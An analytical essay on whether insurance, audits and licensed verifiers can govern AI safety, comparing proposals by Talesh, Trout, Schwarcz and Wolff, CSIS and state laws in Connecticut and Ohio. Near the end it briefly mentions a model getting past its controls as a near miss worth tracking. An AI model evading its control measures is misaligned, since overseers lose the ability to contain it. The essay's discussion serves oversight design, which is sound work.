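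Insurance could correct this, because someone loses money when a certified agent fails. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (February 2026) reported on a policy for ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, that covers data leaks and financial losses caused by false outputs. But established insurers back the policy, so AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on how much of the loss it bears, or on how quickly those insurers would withdraw if its certificates proved unreliable.

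Munich Re's arrangement is simpler. It insures the performance of models it has evaluated itself, so it pays if it overestimates one, and it has to check results later to settle claims. But a model can meet its accuracy target and still cause harm that the target doesn't measure.

Beazley, a specialist insurer in London, asks applicants how they govern AI. This costs little because it requires no auditor, but it doesn't test the system. A company can truthfully say that it has an AI policy while its employees ignore the policy. Unless the underwriter asks for proof, the insurer may learn this only after a claim, as often happened with cyber insurance.

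Illinois will instead require audits by law. From 2028, large frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, will need an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer cannot avoid this by switching to a less demanding insurer, but it might look for a less demanding auditor if it chooses and pays the auditor itself. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan can find violations, but the plan itself may be inadequate. The first audits are more than a year away, so there are no results yet.

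Annual audits may also be too infrequent. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, say that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long by the next audit.

The lead author of that report works at AIUC, and its other authors include people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the report's recommendations resemble Talesh's sequence. One is that reinsurers, which insure insurers, should encourage them to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk and possibly as a minimum condition for cover. Another is that governments should recognize "effective private standards" in regulatory guidance or purchasing rules. AIUC has also begun addressing regulators directly, in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the international Financial Stability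 Board.

Answering a consultation isn't improper, and somebody could address Talesh's objection by checking whether the word "effective" is accurate. So far, though, the case for the certificate is often about appearances. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a compliance firm's guide, recommends certification to companies that want to build trust with customers, executives or board members, and says the certificate shows that a company "takes AI governance seriously". A company could do so and still have an agent that makes harmful mistakes, such as sending money to the wrong account.

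Schwarcz and Wolff predict that greater liability for AI companies could lead insurers to require "symbolic safeguards", which reduce the risk of lawsuits or fines without making the systems much safer. They also expect insurers to bring in lawyers early to keep information about incidents out of court. Schwarcz and Wolff exclude from their predictions some risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, where insurers can collect good data.

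Trout and colleagues propose a partial remedy for the secrecy. Insurers could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and use the findings to improve their standards. The customer's lawyers would probably resist if the report could help a plaintiff. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to set up approved panels of AI specialists who respond to incidents. If those specialists depend on insurers for repeat business, they may have the same conflict of interest as the law firms on cyber panels.

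### Telling real compliance from symbolic compliance

Talesh has not proposed a test for AI safeguards. The signs described here are inferences from what he found in cyber insurance.

One way to judge an audit is by whether the company changes anything before it gets its certificate or policy. A high pass rate is hard to interpret, because companies may fix their systems to pass, as At-Bay's applicants did. It would be more useful to know what auditors found on the first test and what the company then changed. If auditors mostly ask for new documents, the process is probably symbolic.

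Another question is whether the safeguard works in everyday use. Suppose an insurer requires a person to approve any payment over $10,000 that an AI agent wants to make. The company could satisfy an auditor by showing the written rule and the approval button. But if employees approve every request within three seconds, the rule provides no protection. An auditor could discover this by reading the logs, or by submitting a few fraudulent requests to see whether anyone stops them.

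Incident rates are the most direct evidence, but they need a fair comparison. Suppose certified agents cause two claims per million tasks and uncertified agents cause four. If the certified companies already had a rate of two before they applied, certification only identified companies that were already careful, which would still help an insurer choose customers. If their rate fell from four to two while similar uncertified companies stayed at four, the certification process probably made the agents safer.

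It would also be a good sign if the people who write the standard dropped controls that didn't work and added new ones after failures. There is a precedent in medicine, where the Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims and used them to develop recommended practices. Trout and colleagues credit those practices with helping to reduce deaths sharply.

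## What would make insurance useful for governing AI?

Talesh does not think cyber insurers are bound to fail as regulators. He recommends changes for both insurers and government, but does not predict that insurers would then regulate well. His recommendations all concern cybersecurity, so applying them to AI requires inference.

### What Talesh would change

Talesh argues that insurers should keep assessing customers throughout the policy, charge less when there is reliable evidence of good security, require improvements before selling a policy, and actively help customers reduce risk while they are covered. These changes address failures he found in most insurers, which relied on a form that applicants completed once a year, rarely rewarded safer customers, feared losing business if they demanded improvements, and offered preventive services that hardly anyone used.

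According to Talesh, At-Bay, the insurer that made customers close exposed ports, also rewarded applicants for improving their security. An applicant would receive a quote, add a safeguard such as an email filter, and come back for better terms. Most did this before buying the policy, when they had the most to gain.

Pooling insurers' data would require government action. One interviewee explained that the ten largest insurers treat their claims records as a competitive advantage, so only insurers with little data would want to pool it. Talesh proposes requiring insurers to share anonymized data in standard terms and creating a federal bureau to hold the data and publish reports on breaches. He also wants a federal privacy law with regularly updated standards, to clarify vague duties such as "reasonable" security. Above all, he wants officials to stop deferring to insurers when there is no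 evidence that their methods work.

Some of Talesh's remedies could also become symbolic. He dismisses the usual half-hour online security course as a box-ticking exercise, yet he wants governments to mandate training and verify that employees complete it. A completion record would not show whether employees had stopped clicking on fraudulent emails.

### Government support with conditions

Talesh's most detailed proposal is a government backstop, a public promise to pay part of insured losses too large for private insurers. *Uncle Sam Re* (Cunningham and Talesh, 2022) opens with an imagined attack in which hackers use 45,000 internet-connected water heaters to destabilize California's power grid while attacking Amazon's cloud service. In this scenario, the insurers and their reinsurers go bankrupt.

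Their draft law would let the treasury secretary certify an attack as catastrophic if cyber insurance losses were likely to exceed $10 billion, a threshold Talesh admits is arbitrary. Insurers could choose whether to join the program. Those that joined would have to require every customer to meet a government-set security baseline and report incidents. They would also have to accept the government's finding about who carried out an attack and drop their exclusions for acts of war.

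The war exclusions leave customers unsure whether they are covered. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, whose $1.4 billion dispute with insurers over the 2017 NotPetya attack was still in court in 2023.

The security baseline is more relevant to regulation by insurance. An insurer in the program could demand it without worrying that another participant would waive it. But an insurer outside the program could undercut those inside, so the bargain depends on most of the market joining.

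Cunningham and Talesh list several possible criticisms of their draft, including that it sets no limit on what the government pays, requires no deductible from insurers, and gives the government no way to recover the money. The missing deductible is the most serious of these, because insurers that pay nothing toward the largest losses have less reason to prevent them. Talesh thinks the British government was short-sighted to reject a parliamentary committee's suggestion of a cyber backstop for fear that it would harm competition.

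### Why insurance depends on liability

Talesh also wants software makers to pay for damage caused by known flaws they have not fixed. They can currently disclaim responsibility in their contracts, which leaves customers and their insurers with the cost.

AI developers use similar contracts. OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a business paid $50,000 for a model and lost $5 million because of an error, it could recover at most $50,000, so the developer's insurer would have little reason to care about the other $4.95 million.

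These contracts don't bind strangers whom an AI system injures, but they can recover damages only if the law makes someone liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy report, that even mandatory insurance probably won't work without liability.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm to outsiders. If the developer is liable for all of it, its insurer expects to pay $5 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk saves $2.5 million in expected claims, so the insurer should want it. If gaps in the law mean that victims recover only a fifth of their losses, the same safeguard saves only $500,000, which is less than it costs, even if the developer is required to carry insurance.

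This problem affects cyber insurance less, because an insurer that covers the customer's own lost business has a reason to prevent attacks whether or not anyone sues.

Expanding liability would also raise consumer prices. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* points out that liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers. Strict liability, where a company pays even if it was not at fault, would create much more of this duplication, and consumers would pay for it. This objection is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary injuries, because much of the damage from a catastrophe may be uninsured.

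### Who has taken up Talesh's argument?

Writers on AI governance have made little visible use of Talesh's work. CSIS discusses the failures of cyber insurance at length without naming him. The two essays in which Schwarcz and Wolff summarize their paper don't name him either, although their warning about "symbolic safeguards" is close to his vocabulary. Schwarcz knows the book, since his praise for it appears on the cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a long paper by Cristian Trout, lead author of the AIUC report on insuring agents, introduces the debate through Baker, Ben-Shahar, Logue, Abraham and Schwarcz, among others, but not Talesh.

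Talesh may still be cited in the footnotes of the longer academic papers. But the essays and reports written for policymakers make similar arguments without building on his theory. The overlap is still useful evidence, because Wolff's historical research and Talesh's interviews led to much the same conclusion about cyber insurers.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should rely mainly on rules that apply before harm occurs. They want regulators to start requiring companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. They think officials lost two decades in cybersecurity by waiting for insurers to collect the data. California required companies to disclose breaches of personal data from the early 2000s, but Congress did not pass a broader reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022.

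Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. Weil and Arnold see this as a reason to prefer liability, which lets companies choose their own precautions and charges them according to the harm that follows. But Schwarcz and Wolff would start with reporting, which makes sense because regulators can require it without knowing the right safeguards in advance. Reporting would also give insurers more data, and the lack of data is one of the main reasons Schwarcz and Wolff are pessimistic about insurance.

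### Trout's case for compulsory catastrophe insurance

Trout, who is more hopeful about insurers, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. AIUC did not fund the research, which Trout finished before joining, but the company could gain from a law requiring developers to buy coverage.

Trout's model starts from how careful a company would be without insurance. Coverage makes the company less careful, while the insurer's efforts to prevent losses make it more careful. Suppose the public would be best served if a developer spent $100 million a year on safety, but it spends only $60 million because it is racing its competitors. Once insured, it would cut this to $40 million if the insurer required nothing. If the insurer's requirements raise spending to $85 million, insurance has reduced the danger, but if they raise it to only $50 million, the public was better off without insurance. If the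 developer had already been spending the full $100 million, there would have been no shortfall for insurance to correct.

Trout expects insurance to help more with catastrophes that hurt outsiders than with faulty products, which customers already punish. Bankruptcy limits how much a developer can lose in a catastrophe, and its competitors benefit from its safety research without paying for it. An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain more from that research, as a fire insurer that covers every house on a street gains when one owner builds in brick.

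The proposed insurance mandate would cover only catastrophic harm by frontier AI developers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, wants a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The mandate would bar pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because they are not independent enough to restrain it. CSIS says that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual voluntarily. If that failed, the government could make coverage compulsory and have insurers provide it through a joint company.

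A single insurer would remove the obstacle that Talesh's interviewees described most often, because a developer could not threaten to switch to a more lenient competitor. But if developers own the insurer, they may all prefer lenient rules. Trout answers that no single developer would control the board and that members would put pressure on one another. These checks should restrain one reckless member, but they are less reassuring if all the members want to move fast.

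The size of the coverage matters too. An insurer that will pay at most $10 billion wants to prevent a disaster, but it has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $20 billion or $200 billion.

Nuclear power is Trout's main precedent. By the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. Insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety, but they do so alongside a federal regulator and for only about a hundred reactors. The example is therefore better evidence for combining insurance with regulation than for relying on insurance alone.

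Trout accepts much of the criticism of cyber insurers, including the complaint that their lawyers suppress useful findings, and thinks only transparency rules and clearer liability will fix this. But Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have begun to improve. They now scan customers' systems continuously and broadly agree on some of the controls they require, two changes Talesh recommended. AI insurers also have an advantage over the first nuclear insurers because they can test a live system cheaply.

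Trout adds that even crude prices can help. A premium that rises with the number of users gives a developer a reason to expand more slowly. Such a premium still wouldn't reward safeguards, and it wouldn't reflect the risk from a dangerous model that the developer used only internally, which would have no outside users.

### CSIS's plan for data and verifiers

CSIS uses Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence to argue that cyber insurers failed because they lacked shared incident data, common standards and a way to see inside customers' systems. It says governments should help build these for AI insurance from the start. Talesh's interviews only partly support this explanation of the failure. His interviewees also blamed competition, and better data would not stop an insurer from winning customers by requiring less of them.

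The first of CSIS's four recommendations is an incident database at NIST, the federal standards agency. It would be modeled on an aviation program that gives pilots confidentiality and limited protection from penalties when they report near misses. Companies would report most AI incidents voluntarily but would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. CSIS expects actuaries to use this data to estimate how often incidents occur, but voluntary reports are better suited to showing how things go wrong, because nobody knows what share of incidents companies report.

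Second, CSIS wants the National Association of Insurance Commissioners to convene a working group on AI exclusions. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps in coverage, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Talesh, citing a 1999 study by the legal scholar Susan Randall, recounts how insurers withheld fees from the association until it agreed to curb its oversight of how they treated customers. That history is a reason to watch the working group closely, because if it relies mainly on insurers' advice, it could end up endorsing the exclusions they have already written.

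The third recommendation is that Congress prepare a backstop for AI catastrophes now but introduce it only once there is data to design it. Unlike Cunningham and Talesh's draft, the backstop would use industry money before public money. CSIS cites a sketch from the AIUC report in which about $500 million of private coverage would pay first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion and a model failure caused $30 billion of insured losses, the government would pay the remaining $9.5 billion.

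In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) support their optimism about AI coverage by pointing out that cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. CSIS replies that if they are right, a government backstop would never be used and would cost nothing. CSIS's claim is too optimistic, because companies that expect a government rescue may take less care, which Trout calls "charity hazard". The growth of the cyber market shows that insurers can sell coverage for a new technology, but not that they can make it safer.

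Finally, CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to verify AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed this idea, paid for the CSIS paper. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. The state will set the outcomes it wants, and the verifiers will write the technical criteria and check systems against them. Companies can choose whether to take part, and verification will count as evidence in their favor if someone sues.

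Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public license, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a developer could still look for the most lenient of the five verifiers. The state could prevent this by assigning a verifier to each developer.

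Ohio's bill, which was still in committee in August 2026, goes further than Connecticut's law. A verified company would be presumed not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked for, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment. This would write the last stage of Talesh's theory into law, because courts would have to treat a certificate as a sign of safety even if verification hadn't been shown to work. It would also weaken the liability that gives insurers a reason to prevent harm. Weil and Arnold warn that such protections reduce a company's incentive to take precautions the rules don't require. Talesh would accept a legal shield for software makers if the government could set a verifiable standard of care.

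### Comparing the proposals

Talesh's findings suggest four questions to ask of any plan to govern through insurance, although he has not applied them to AI. The table includes his own cyber proposals for comparison.

| Proposal | Who gathers the data? | Who verifies safety? | Who sets the standard? | Who checks whether harm falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talesh (cyber) | A federal bureau, from compulsory reports | Insurers, throughout the policy | Federal government | Nobody named, though the bureau would publish breach reports |
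| Schwarcz and Wolff | Regulators, from compulsory reports | Companies, through required audits and tests | Regulators | Regulators, using incident data |
| Trout | The specialized insurer, helped by disclosure laws | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer, through its own losses |
| CSIS | NIST | Licensed verifiers | Governments set goals; private bodies write technical criteria | The University of Connecticut, for that state's pilot |

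Trout's plan gives one organization all four jobs. The justification is that the insurer pays if it does them badly, but because catastrophes are rare, it could take decades to find out whether it has. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without one is 90 percent. Even at 5 percent a year, ten years without a disaster are more likely than not. An outside body would therefore need to track near misses as well, such as when a model got past its controls but did no damage.

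Connecticut's law requires the University of Connecticut to recommend whether to make the pilot permanent. The safest companies may be the most likely to volunteer, so to judge the results, the university would also need participants' incident records from before they joined and records from similar companies that stayed out.
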